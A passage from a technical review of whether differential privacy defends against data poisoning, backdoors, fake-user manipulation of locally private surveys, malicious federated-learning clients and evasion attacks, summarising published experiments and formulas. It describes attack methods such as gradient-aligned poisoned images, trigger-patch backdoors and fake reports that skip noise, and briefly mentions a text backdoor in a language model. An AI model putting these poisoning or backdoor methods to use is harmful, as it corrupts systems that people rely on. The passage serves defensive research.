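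The result is therefore compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that a few poisoned records hardly affect a private learner. It still answers the operator's question, because in this experiment the noise did far more damage to the typical target than the attack it was supposed to prevent. Oprea and Jagielski also found that the targets most exposed to poisoning were the ones private models most often got wrong. The correlation between poisoning damage and the private models' accuracy was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST.

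Clipping without noise did better, though not reliably. It beat ordinary training on 45% of targets at C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2 and 50% at C = 0.4. At C = 0.2 it lowered accuracy by one percentage point. There were only 20 targets, and the results varied widely between them. At C = 0.05, the tightest clipping, the model fitted the data poorly and the typical target was much worse off than with no defence.

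The experiment shows that a private learner can be a bad defence against poisoning, and that clipping can sometimes help even when training is not private. Oprea and Jagielski never combined clipping with noise, so the experiment does not show that the noise in DP-SGD is useless. They acknowledge that DP-SGD may protect in other ways, and that large neural networks may behave differently from linear models.

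Hong and colleagues varied clipping and noise separately, and their results differ by attack. Clipping alone worked best against flipped labels. Against several coordinated records, only noise lowered the attack's success rate, because many short gradients that point the same way still add up after clipping. Noise strong enough to hide those gradients also kept the model from learning most of what it should have.

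Another of their experiments gives better evidence on the role of privacy. They trained logistic regression on clean Purchase-100 records with clipping and slight noise, then retrained it without either on data that included one poisoned record. The first stage's privacy guarantee therefore doesn't cover the poisoned record. Yet the attack succeeded on only 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% when both stages used ordinary training. When only the retraining used DP-SGD, the attack succeeded on 17.8%.

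Nothing limited the poisoned record's influence here, so such a limit cannot explain the protection. Hong and colleagues think private training changed the model's decision boundary. In a toy example with two-dimensional data, the privately trained model was more confident about points near the boundary, so an attacker would need larger updates to change its answers. However, an attacker who could add several records still succeeded every time, needing 3.5 of them on average instead of 1.8.

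Some of these successes may have a simpler explanation, reduced fit, because a model that learns less from every record also learns less from the attacker's. This could be tested by comparing a private model with an ordinary one that has the same clean accuracy, for example because its training stopped early. If both resisted poisoning equally well, clipping and noise would offer no protection beyond reduced fit. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Oprea and Jagielski ran this comparison.

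### An attacker who expects the noise

Hong and colleagues assumed that poisoned gradients stand out. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents a clean-label attack on one target image, which relies on the direction of the poisoned gradients instead of their length. The attacker alters other images until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient the target would produce with a false label. Training on the altered images then also teaches the model to misclassify the target, which is not in the training data.

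To make the poison, the attacker takes a model already trained on clean data and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce

1 − cos(g, g₁ + … + g_P).

Here g is the gradient of the target with the false label, g₁ to g_P are the gradients of the P altered images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so clipping largely preserves the property this attack relies on.

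The attack was very effective against ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels. An 18-layer network trained from scratch on the altered dataset misclassified the target as planned about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on other images, about 92%, fell by only roughly 0.1 percentage points. The attack also worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, when the researchers altered 0.1% of the training images.

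Geiping and colleagues then tried clipping and noise as a defence. Pushing the attack's success below 15% lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is about 2,000 extra errors to protect one image. An operator might accept this if the target mattered enough, but so many errors would leave a luggage scanner of little use, even if they stopped an attacker from fooling it about one particular bag, which is the example the paper gives.

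Geiping and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows about the defence. While preparing the poison, this attacker clips the poisoned gradients and adds noise to them, just as the operator will. The attacker draws fresh noise each time the angle is measured, which favours alterations whose gradients still point in the intended direction under typical noise. They describe the method as naive but found it a good baseline counter-attack.

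To save computation, however, they clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, so their defence was not quite DP-SGD. In the three-example batch from the introduction to DP-SGD, the gradients added up to (−28.6, −38.6) before clipping because one outlier dominated. Clipping that total to length 1 gives about (−0.6, −0.8), which is the direction of the outlier's gradient. Clipping each example first gave a total of (0.8, 0.6). Batch clipping therefore does not limit how much one record can change the direction of a step, and the usual calculation of ε does not apply. The experiment is better evidence about noisy training in general than about DP-SGD at a known privacy budget.

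### Adding the noise to the images

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) looked for a defence that would reduce accuracy less. They changed the training images instead of the gradients, mainly using mixup, which averages several randomly chosen images and averages their labels in the same way. This dilutes a poisoned image with others that are probably clean. Mixup also tends to improve accuracy, whereas gradient noise reduces it.

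They tested mixup and three related methods (cutout, CutMix and MaxUp) against the *Witches' Brew* attack on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the data poisoned. Cutout blacks out a random patch of each image, and CutMix fills the patch with part of another image. MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The adaptive attacker knew which method the operator would use.

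| Training images | Success of unprepared attacker | Success of adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 73% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% |

Mixing four images seemed to stop the attack almost completely, but the attack's success rate rose from 5% to 55% when the attacker prepared for this defence. Each figure comes from about 20 trials, so differences of 5 or 10 percentage points mean little, but this rise is well beyond chance. On ImageNet, mixing four images reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, though in only ten trials.

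Borgnia and colleagues then added random noise from a Laplace distribution to the pixels. When they combined MaxUp with enough noise, typically 16 of 255 brightness levels, the adaptive attack failed completely. They report a better trade-off between security and accuracy than from filtering out suspicious images or training with DP-SGD. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against their DP-SGD baseline, but that baseline was weak. It used very little noise, and it clipped whole batches because the network contained batch normalization.

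They also proved a privacy guarantee for mixup with Laplace noise. In a mixture of k images, each image contributes only 1/k of the result, so less noise is enough to hide it. If the noise has scale σ and the procedure produces T mixtures from n images, the guarantee is

ε = T · ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ))),

which is never more than T/(kσ). Mixing k images therefore makes the guarantee at least k times stronger than noise alone.

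The resulting ε is still very large, about 210 for 50,000 mixtures of four CIFAR-10 images with noise of 16/255. This figure assumes that the differences between any two images, summed over all pixel values, total at most 1. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so if each ranges from 0 to 1, the total can reach 3,072, and ε is then far larger. With 500 poisoned images, a guarantee this weak rules out nothing. The proof also covers only mixup, but the method that stopped the adaptive attacker was MaxUp.

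Borgnia and colleagues found that attack success fell roughly in line with the calculated ε as they mixed more images or added more noise. So ε may help rank settings of the same defence even when it provides no guarantee. But mixing and noise also change what the network learns, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of privacy.

### Backdoors and more recent work

Private training has done better against backdoors. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) took an image network pretrained on ImageNet and trained its final layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a small patch on half of the images in one class, about 5% of the training data, and gave them the label of another class. The undefended model had an accuracy of 91.2% on clean images, and the trigger worked on 98.1% of test images from the attacked class.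 When the attacker patched only a tenth of the class, about 1% of the data, DP-SGD with ε = 2 held the trigger's success to 1% or less with an accuracy of 88.7%. Group privacy can't explain this, since its multiplier for 500 records at ε = 2 is e¹⁰⁰⁰. More noise generally reduced both accuracy and the trigger's success, while the effect of clipping depended on the optimizer and its learning rate. Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, a private method in which many "teacher" models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the labels for a final model. PATE resisted backdoors best with its noise switched off, when it gave no privacy. Its resistance came from splitting the data and ignoring examples on which the teachers disagreed, much as Oprea and Jagielski would have predicted. For DP-SGD, the noise seems to have helped, though accuracy fell by about 2.6 percentage points. Razmi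 and colleagues did not test an attacker who had prepared for either defence.

These studies date from 2019 to 2023, and most used linear models or small image networks. The more recent *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates how much accuracy DP-SGD can guarantee under poisoning on MNIST and CIFAR-10, instead of measuring the effects of particular attacks. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present software for testing how a defence against one threat affects others, and use it to test DP-SGD against a text backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model. They class any effect of DP-SGD on poisoning as an "unintended interaction", and write that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind such interactions.

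Hong and colleagues tested indiscriminate poisoning only on a linear model, without calculating ε, and with attacks that did not account for clipping. To fill this gap, a modern test would attack a neural network trained with DP-SGD at a stated ε, let the attacker prepare for the clipping and noise, and compare the results with those for a non-private network of the same clean accuracy.

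## Does it matter who adds the noise?

In the experiments so far, the party that trained the model also added the noise, so a poisoned record went through the same clipping and noise as any other. In local DP, each user's device adds noise to its data before sending it, so the server receives only noisy reports. Google has used local DP to collect the default homepages of Chrome users, and Apple has used it to find popular emojis. An attacker who controls some of the devices can switch off their noise.

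Let R be the random procedure that turns a user's value into a report. R satisfies ε-local DP if, for any two values x and x′ and any set Y of reports,

Pr[R(x) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ Y].

The inequality compares two values that one user might hold, so a single report reveals little, even to the server. If every device runs R, group privacy also limits the effect of k users who lie about their values. It does not limit the effect of reports that R did not produce.

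### A yes/no question

The oldest method of this kind is randomized response. Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. The device reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise, so the average report from a user with value x is

x · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The noise pulls the average towards zero. To remove this bias, the server multiplies every report by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). A fake user can skip the noise and always send +1, but the server still scales up that report.

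Suppose half the honest users would answer "yes", and 5% of all users are fake and always report "yes". Without privacy protection, the survey would show 52.5% "yes".

| ε | Chance of a true report | Scaling factor | Estimated share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 4.1 | 60.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.2 | 55.4% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.1 | 52.8% |

Stronger privacy therefore helps the attacker, whereas group privacy implies the reverse for central DP. The fake users' influence is amplified only because they skip the noise. If they claimed to hold +1 but let their devices randomize it, the estimate would average 52.5% at every ε.

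Scaling also magnifies the random error from honest users, by the same factor as the attack. With n users, m of them fake, the attack shifts the average by the scaling factor times m/n, while the typical random error is about the scaling factor divided by √n. The attack is therefore larger than the typical error whenever m exceeds √n, which is about a thousand fake users in a survey of a million people.

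Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that a better algorithm on the server could not avoid the problem in any protocol where each user sends a single message. Any locally private procedure for yes/no data is equivalent to running randomized response and then processing its output, so an attack on randomized response works against all of them. In their attack, m randomly chosen users all send +1. The resulting reports look much like those of an honest population whose average is higher by at least the scaling factor times m/n. The server cannot reliably tell the two cases apart, so in one of them its estimate must be wrong by at least half that difference, with at least a small fixed probability.

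The damage can be worse when users choose among many options. If the server wants the frequencies of d words, Cheu and colleagues show that m corrupted users can distort the estimated distribution by about m√d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. Lying about their words would distort it by only about m/n. With ε = 1 and 10,000 words, corrupting roughly 1% of users is enough to make the estimate useless. The simplest extension of randomized response, in which each user sends one noisy bit per word, is even more vulnerable. It allows an error about √d times larger than other protocols that are equally accurate without an attack.

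### Fake users in census and emergency data

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied an attacker with the more specific aim of making chosen items look popular. The attacker creates fake accounts, which can be cheap. The paper cites prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account.

One of their datasets lists the cities of 389,894 people from the 2017 US census data. Under the optimal unary encoding protocol, an honest device writes a string of 102 bits, one per city, with a 1 for the user's city and 0 elsewhere. It then keeps the 1 with probability 1/2 and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), or 27% at ε = 1. An honest report therefore contains about 28 ones on average. A fake user can set the bits of ten target cities to 1 and add 17 other ones at random, so that the report has about as many ones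 as an honest report. After the server corrects for the noise, the fake report counts as about 3.2 votes for each of the ten cities.

If 5% of users are fake, the combined estimated share of the ten cities rises by 5% × 10 × 3.16, or 158 percentage points. Fake users who only lied about their city could raise it by at most 5 points. A combined share above 100% is impossible, so the server can rescale the estimates to be non-negative and add up to 100%. It can also look for groups of bits that are 1 together in suspiciously many reports. Cao and colleagues tested both defences on three protocols, with ε = 1 and ten target cities.

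| Protocol | No defence | Rescaling | Removing suspected fakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report one city, sometimes a random one | +272 | +43 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Report a string of bits | +158 | +46 | 0 | 0 |
| Report a noisy hash of the city | +118 | +43 | +118 | +43 |

The figures are percentage points added to the ten cities' combined share. In the third protocol, each user picks a hash function that sorts the cities into a few groups, then reports a noisy group number. Detection failed there because the attacker could rarely find a hash function that put all ten cities in one group. Each fake user therefore supported a different subset of the ten, and no single combination of cities stood out. An attacker can also evade detection in the bit-string protocol by having each fake user support only some of the targets, but this reduces the gain.

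Fake users also corrupted lists of the most common items. When 5% of users were fake, all ten randomly chosen targets entered the top 15 in the census data, a table of fire department calls and synthetic data. Fake users who followed the protocol could not get any target into the top 20, even when they made up 10% of the total. Changing ε made almost no difference here, unlike in the frequency estimates.

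### Later attacks and defences

Numerical data such as ages and incomes can be less vulnerable. *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that pushes the estimated distribution towards its upper end. The attack worked less well when the server chose the hash functions or fitted a smooth distribution to the reports. By about ε = 1, the attack did little better than lying about the values. The paper's detector simulates honest users' reports and compares them with those the server receives. With 5% fake users, it ranked attacked data as more suspicious than clean data over 92% of the time for several of the more vulnerable protocols.

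For categorical data, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, detected fake users by checking how many ones their reports contained. In the original attack, every fake report contains the expected number of ones, while the number in honest reports varies. This check raised the F1 score for detecting fake users from about 0.3 to 0.8. The F1 score accounts for both missed fakes and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. They then designed an adaptive attack that varies the number of ones as honest devices do, and the score fell to 0.

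The fallback is to detect an attack without identifying the fake users. The server adds up the estimated counts of all items that are clearly above the noise. If the sum exceeds the number of users, somebody has probably inflated it. Against the adaptive attack, this test was right in all or nearly all trials with at least 5% fake users. With 1%, which still meant more than 2,000 fake users in the smallest dataset, it was no better or barely better than chance in six of nine settings.

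Once the test flags an attack, the server can collect the data again or try to repair the estimates. Li and colleagues found that the most useful repair was simply to require that frequencies be non-negative and add up to 100%. Methods built specifically to undo attacks were not consistently better. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) extends the attacks to rankings, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) extends them to counts of triangles in graphs.

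### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model on data that stay with their owners, called clients in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). In each round, a server sends out the current model, some clients train it on their own data, and the server averages the updates they return. A malicious client can return any update it chooses.

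Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared two places to add noise. In what they call local DP, each client trains with DP-SGD, which clips the gradient of each record and adds noise, and then sends the trained model to the server. In central DP, clients train without noise, a clipping step limits the length of each client's whole update, and the server adds noise to the combined updates. Local DP protects single records, while central DP protects everything a client contributes, so the same ε does not give the same privacy in both.

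They also tested privacy attacks, but the only poisoning attacks they tried were backdoors. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 24 of 2,400 clients took part in each round. One of the 24 was always an attacker, who turned a corner pixel white in images and labelled them "0". On CIFAR-10, the attacker was one of ten clients in each round and labelled red cars as cats.

| Defence | EMNIST: backdoor success | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
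|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Clipping updates, no noise | 7% | about 90% | 26% | no loss reported |
| Clients add noise (ε = 3; 2.5) | 10% | 62% | 10% | 67% |
| Server adds noise (ε = 3; 2.8) | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |

Noise from the server weakened the backdoor slightly more than noise from the clients and reduced accuracy less. (One passage gives 69% instead of 62% for client noise on EMNIST.) With weaker privacy on EMNIST, the backdoor worked 47% of the time with client noise at ε = 7.5 and 38% with server noise at ε = 8. Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of DP defend better than earlier methods, but on EMNIST, tight clipping without noise defended almost as well as the server's noise and reduced accuracy far less. On CIFAR-10, the noise seemed to help.

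Group privacy does not explain these results. The calculation of ε for central DP assumes that the server picks clients at random, so each client takes part in few rounds, but the experiment put an attacker in every round.

The client-noise row also applies only if the attacker runs DP-SGD as instructed. When only the honest clients did so, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. Naseri and colleagues suggest that DP restricts the models an honest client can reach, while the attacker can still choose any model and so has more influence on the average. With 30 attackers among 100 clients on EMNIST, accuracy also fell from about 96% to 76%.

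This differs from the amplification in randomized response, where a fake user can send only +1 or −1 and the damage comes from the server scaling the reports to undo the noise. Here the server does no such scaling, but clipping and noise weaken the honest clients' training, and nothing limits the size of an attacker's update. Central DP can have the same weakness if clients do their own clipping, because an attacker could skip it. The paper's text assigns clipping to the server, but its pseudocode assigns it to the client.

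Some federated protocols do resemble randomized response. In one called LDP-FL, clients replace each model parameter with one of two values, both at a distance of r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) from the middle of a range of half-width r. The fraction that multiplies r is the one from the yes/no survey, and at ε = 1 it puts each reported parameter more than twice as far from the middle as any true value can be. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) attacked LDP-FL in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, using 2 malicious clients out of 20 that trained their models to make errors. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, the shared model's error rose from 19% to 48% when the malicious clients randomized their parameters as the protocol requires, and to 87% when they didn't. Attackers who also knew the number of clients could push the error to about 89% even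 with the randomization.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the client-side DP-SGD that Naseri and colleagues had used, this time to reduce overall accuracy. On MNIST, with ε = 13, two malicious clients raised the error from 5% to 85% even though they clipped their gradients and added noise. They could take more training steps than the honest clients, and clipping each step does not limit the size of the total update. Skipping the clipping and noise raised the error to 89%, about as bad as guessing. Wang and colleagues did not run the same attacks on federated learning without differential privacy, where plain averaging is already vulnerable to malicious clients, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage local DP caused.

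Replacing the average with a more robust rule helped, but not against attackers who prepared for it. One such rule, Multi-Krum, keeps only the updates closest to the others. Attackers who could see the honest clients' updates kept their own just close enough to be accepted. Against the two protocols based on DP-SGD, they pushed the error above 60% by controlling 15% of clients. Against LDP-FL, they needed 20% to 25% of clients to do the same on the two simpler image sets.

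DP can therefore limit an attacker when someone else clips the attacker's contribution and adds the noise, as a trusted server does in central DP. Local DP doesn't provide this limit when the attacker's own device adds the noise, and it multiplies the attacker's influence in surveys that correct for the noise. Users who do not trust a server with their data need another way to enforce the protocol. Cheu and colleagues suggest having software prove that a device ran the randomizer, or using cryptography to compute the central version jointly so that no single party sees the raw data.

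## Does private training make evasion easier or harder?

Private training can affect evasion only through the kind of model that clipping and noise produce, and researchers have reported that it makes evasion easier in some cases and harder in others. Most researchers measure robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated limit. The limit usually applies to the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some experiments instead limit the distance between the original and altered images.

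### Noise and clipping in a linear model

Both effects can occur in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results into a score and answers by whether that score is positive. To isolate the noise, suppose that 784 pixels, the number in an MNIST image, are all irrelevant to the answer. Their ideal weights are zero, but private training leaves each with a random weight of standard deviation s = 0.01.

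On an unaltered image, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. They shift the score by a random amount with standard deviation s‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector. For an image of length 9, that is 0.09. An attacker who knows the weights can prevent the cancellation by raising every pixel with a positive weight by γ and lowering every pixel with a negative one by γ. All d contributions then push the score the same way, and the average shift is

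γ · d · s · √(2/π),

where √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the average size of a standard normal random number. With γ = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 784 × 0.01 × 0.80 ≈ 0.63, seven times the typical effect on an unaltered image. (A pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way, which could cut this by up to half.) If the rest of the model gives an image a score of 0.5, the noise will almost never change the answer by itself, but this attacker usually can. A private model can therefore have good clean accuracy and still be easy to fool.

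Clipping can also make evasion harder. Ordinary training puts some weight on pixels that hardly matter, because it fits quirks of the training images. If those weights have size 0.01, the attacker can shift the score by 0.78. They tend to come from images the model gets wrong, which have the longest gradients, so clipping limits those images' effect on the weights. If clipping reduced the unwanted weights to 0.002, the attacker's shift would fall to 0.16. More generally, T steps with learning rate η and clipping norm C can move the weights by at most ηCT, apart from the noise. Slower growth helps only if it changes the weights' relative sizes, because doubling every weight doubles both the image's score and the attacker's shift, leaving every answer the same.

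### The first experiments

The first detailed tests suggested that private training makes evasion easier. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. For DP-SGD, they used a noise multiplier of σ = 1.3 and a clipping norm of C = 1, which gave ε below 5. Clean accuracy was 96.5% with DP-SGD and 99.1% without.

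The gap widened under 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, where robust accuracy was 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one. At a limit of 0.2, accuracy fell to 4.4% and 10.2%, and at 0.3 both networks failed on nearly every image. The private network's decision boundary was also about 15% closer to the average test image and more sharply curved. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD cut clean accuracy from 81.3% to 70.1%, so Tursynbek and colleagues thought comparing robust accuracy would be uninformative. They did measure the distance to the decision boundary, which was about 11% shorter for the private network.

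They then varied the noise and the clipping norm. More noise made the network easier to fool, as the linear model predicts. A larger clipping norm did too, because DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to that norm. To separate the two effects, they held the noise constant and changed only the clipping. Tighter clipping then reduced robustness, but this test doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because shortening the gradients while keeping the noise the same size increases the noise relative to the gradients.

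At large clipping norms, however, accuracy levelled off as the attack grew stronger, and it levelled off higher when the norm was larger. The attack here was the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full limit in the direction that raises the error. Tursynbek and colleagues took the plateau as a sign that privacy and robustness can sometimes go together, perhaps because noise helps training escape poor solutions.

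### Apparent robustness from useless gradients

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that gradient masking can make privately trained models seem robust. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero, enormous or otherwise uninformative, so that an attack relying on them fails even though slightly altered images can still fool the model. An attacker using another method can still find these images.

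They trained two small networks on MNIST, one based on the older LeNet design and one of their own, with several noise multipliers (σ) and clipping norms (C). Their own network reproduced the plateau. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image, even at a limit of 0.3 per pixel. They therefore tried the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, using only the model's predictions.

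The table gives the share of correctly classified images on which this attack succeeded within a distance of 1. It also gives the distance the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to fool the network every time. That attack does use gradients, to search for the smallest change that works.

| Training | Own network: boundary attack | Own network: distance needed | LeNet: boundary attack | LeNet: distance needed |
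|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 1.20 | 27.5% | 1.21 |
| C = 1, no noise | 19.5% | 1.41 | 38.0% | 1.11 |
| C = 1, σ = 3 | 26.0% | 1.24 | 40.9% | 1.01 |
| C = 10, no noise | 17.0% | 1.38 | 41.2% | 1.12 |
| C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 86.9% | 0.45 | 57.2% | 0.83 |
| C = 10, σ = 3 | 93.6% | 0.50 | 91.5% | 0.15 |

The settings that had seemed robust under PGD were among the least robust. In the first network, clipping without noise made the Carlini–Wagner attack harder, and adding noise then made it easier, as in the linear model. In LeNet, clipping alone slightly reduced robustness on most measures, so its benefit seems to depend on the architecture. In both networks, noise did far more harm at C = 10 than at C = 1.

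This is unsurprising given the size of the noise. With C = 10, σ = 2, batches of 250 and a learning rate of 0.05, each step adds noise with a typical size of 0.004 to every weight. Over the 12,000 training steps, this would accumulate to about 0.44 per weight if the gradients did nothing to counteract it. With C = 1, the accumulated noise would be about 0.044.

Boenisch and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, in which the attacker finds altered images using one model and tries them on another. Masked gradients don't prevent this, because the attacker can choose a first model whose gradients are informative. The private networks on which PGD had stalled appeared to be the most vulnerable to transferred images. Images that worked against an ordinary network were generally more likely to work against a private one than the reverse. The private networks had more gradients that were exactly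 zero. In the researchers' own design, the private network's nonzero gradients were up to about twenty times as large as the ordinary network's.

The final experiment was a deliberate search for settings that produce gradient masking. With σ = 2, C = 7 and 20 passes through the data, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a distance of 1.82, against 1.20 for the ordinary network, so the private network seemed much more robust. But the boundary attack fooled it on 82.7% of images within a distance of 1. With C = 5 and 50 passes, the boundary attack's success rate was 95.3%. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a rise from 19% to 95% as the effect of DP-SGD on membership inference, but these are success rates for the boundary attack, and the 95% comes from a network chosen for its masked gradients.

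Boenisch and colleagues tested only on MNIST and report neither ε nor clean accuracy, so some of their noisiest networks may have been too inaccurate to deploy. Their results still show that testing a private model's robustness requires attacks that work without its gradients.

### Private models that resist evasion better

Zhang and Bu (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that earlier researchers had chosen poor training settings. An operator can change the learning rate and the clipping norm C without weakening the privacy guarantee ε for a given training run, because the noise scales with C.

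Zhang and Bu's main experiment used SimCLRv2, a large network already pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. They privately trained a linear classifier on the network's features for CIFAR-10. At ε = 2, with settings that earlier work had chosen for high accuracy, the private model reached 92.7% on clean images. A PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 (about 0.016) reduced its accuracy to 0.03%, while an ordinary model kept 16.0%. They then searched for the settings that gave each kind of training its highest robust accuracy. With those settings, the private model kept 68.9% under the same attack and the ordinary one 53.6%, with clean accuracies of 89.9% and 94.3%.

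| Experiment | ε | C | Limit per pixel | Clean accuracy: private (ordinary) | Robust accuracy: private (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues, MNIST | under 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 96.5% (99.1%) | 60.9% (80.4%) |
| Zhang and Bu, MNIST | 2 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 98.0% (99.2%) | 77.7% (82.1%) |
| Same | 8 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 98.5% (99.2%) | 85.8% (82.1%) |
| Same, Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 86.0% (89.8%) | 67.1% (53.4%) |
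| Same, CIFAR-10, tuned for accuracy | 2 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 92.7% (94.6%) | 0.03% (16.0%) |
| Same, CIFAR-10, tuned for robustness | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.016 | 89.9% (94.3%) | 68.9% (53.6%) |

All the robust accuracies come from PGD except those for Fashion-MNIST, which come from a stronger version that adjusts its step size and gave lower figures. The ordinary Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy was 53.4% under this version and 64.4% under plain PGD. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models had no pre-training, so public data can't explain the advantage on Fashion-MNIST.

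The results were less encouraging on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Attacks that could change each pixel by at most 2/255 reduced the accuracy of nearly every model, private or not, to about 2% or less. Under a milder limit, an ordinary 18-layer network kept 66.9% accuracy and a private one with ε = 8 kept 57.4%. Zhang and Bu had not searched carefully for robust settings on CelebA.

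One proposed explanation considers two classes of points scattered around opposite centres, one more widely than the other. A linear classifier trained on clean data places its boundary close to the compact class to leave room for the scattered one. An attacker can then easily push points from the compact class across the boundary, so the most robust boundary lies further from that class. During training, points on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it influence its position, and those from the scattered class have more influence in total. Tight clipping gives every point equal influence, so the boundary can be nearer the most robust position.

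The theorem shows that if private training moves the boundary in this direction by any amount, the resulting classifier is the most robust linear one for attacks of some particular size, which may not be the size the operator worries about. The analysis also assumes that all the weights are fixed at 1 and only the boundary's position is learned, so it leaves out the noise on irrelevant weights that caused the damage in the linear model above.

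### Why the results differ

The two sets of papers disagree less on MNIST than their titles suggest. At ε = 2, Zhang and Bu also found the private network less robust than the ordinary one, by 4 percentage points at a limit of 0.063. Tursynbek and colleagues found a gap of nearly 20 points at a limit of 0.1, partly because they tested a stronger attack.

The clipping norm probably explains much of the rest. Zhang and Bu used C = 0.1 on MNIST, while Tursynbek and colleagues used C = 1 in their main experiment and Boenisch and colleagues used values up to 10. When C is larger than most gradient norms, raising it adds noise but little extra signal from the data. A small C with a larger learning rate gives useful steps of similar size, with less noise relative to them.

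On CIFAR-10, step size seems to matter most. When nearly all gradients are longer than C, the product of the learning rate and C determines how far each step goes. This product was 0.4 in the private models tuned for accuracy, but only about 0.03 in the robust ones with ε = 4 and ε = 8. (For ε = 2, the paper lists a learning rate of 4, which doesn't fit this pattern and may be a misprint.) In ordinary training, cutting the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.0625 also raised robust accuracy, from 16.0% to 53.6%, and barely lowered clean accuracy. A large part of the improvement therefore comes from training a classifier in small steps on good public features, which an operator can do without private training.

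The private model therefore led by 15 percentage points at a limit of 4/255, but by only one or two at 2/255. Its clean accuracy was also 4 points lower, and an ordinary model that gave up as much clean accuracy might have matched it under attack. Zhang and Bu partly addressed this by plotting models at different points in training, with ε = 8. They found no ordinary model that beat the private ones on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. But they searched over two settings for the private models, the clipping norm and the learning rate, and ordinary training has only the learning rate. The stated ε also covers only one training run, and trying many settings on private data reveals more about that data.

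Gradient masking also remains a concern, because all of Zhang and Bu's attacks use gradients and one of their results shows such an attack failing. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of only 0.87. The private model tuned for accuracy kept 0.03% accuracy when attacked within that per-value limit, so its accuracy cannot be higher against an attacker who may move the image a distance of 1. Yet the attack limited to a distance of 1 left it with 9.5% accuracy, and doubling the distance made no difference. The robust models show no such contradiction, and their accuracy fell steadily as the per-value limit grew, to about 1% at 16/255. That is reassuring, but a gradient-free attack or adversarial images made against another model would be a better check.

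### A theory for two-layer networks

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, subtitled "How DP-SGD Harms Fairness and Robustness", extended the theory to a simple convolutional network with two layers. Each input in their model has two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class and the other contains random noise. They prove that, after T training steps, the average loss under attack is at most the bound for clean inputs plus a term of order

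[ TC/m + √(Td) · σₙ/m + √d · σ₀ ] · ζ · d^(1−1/p).

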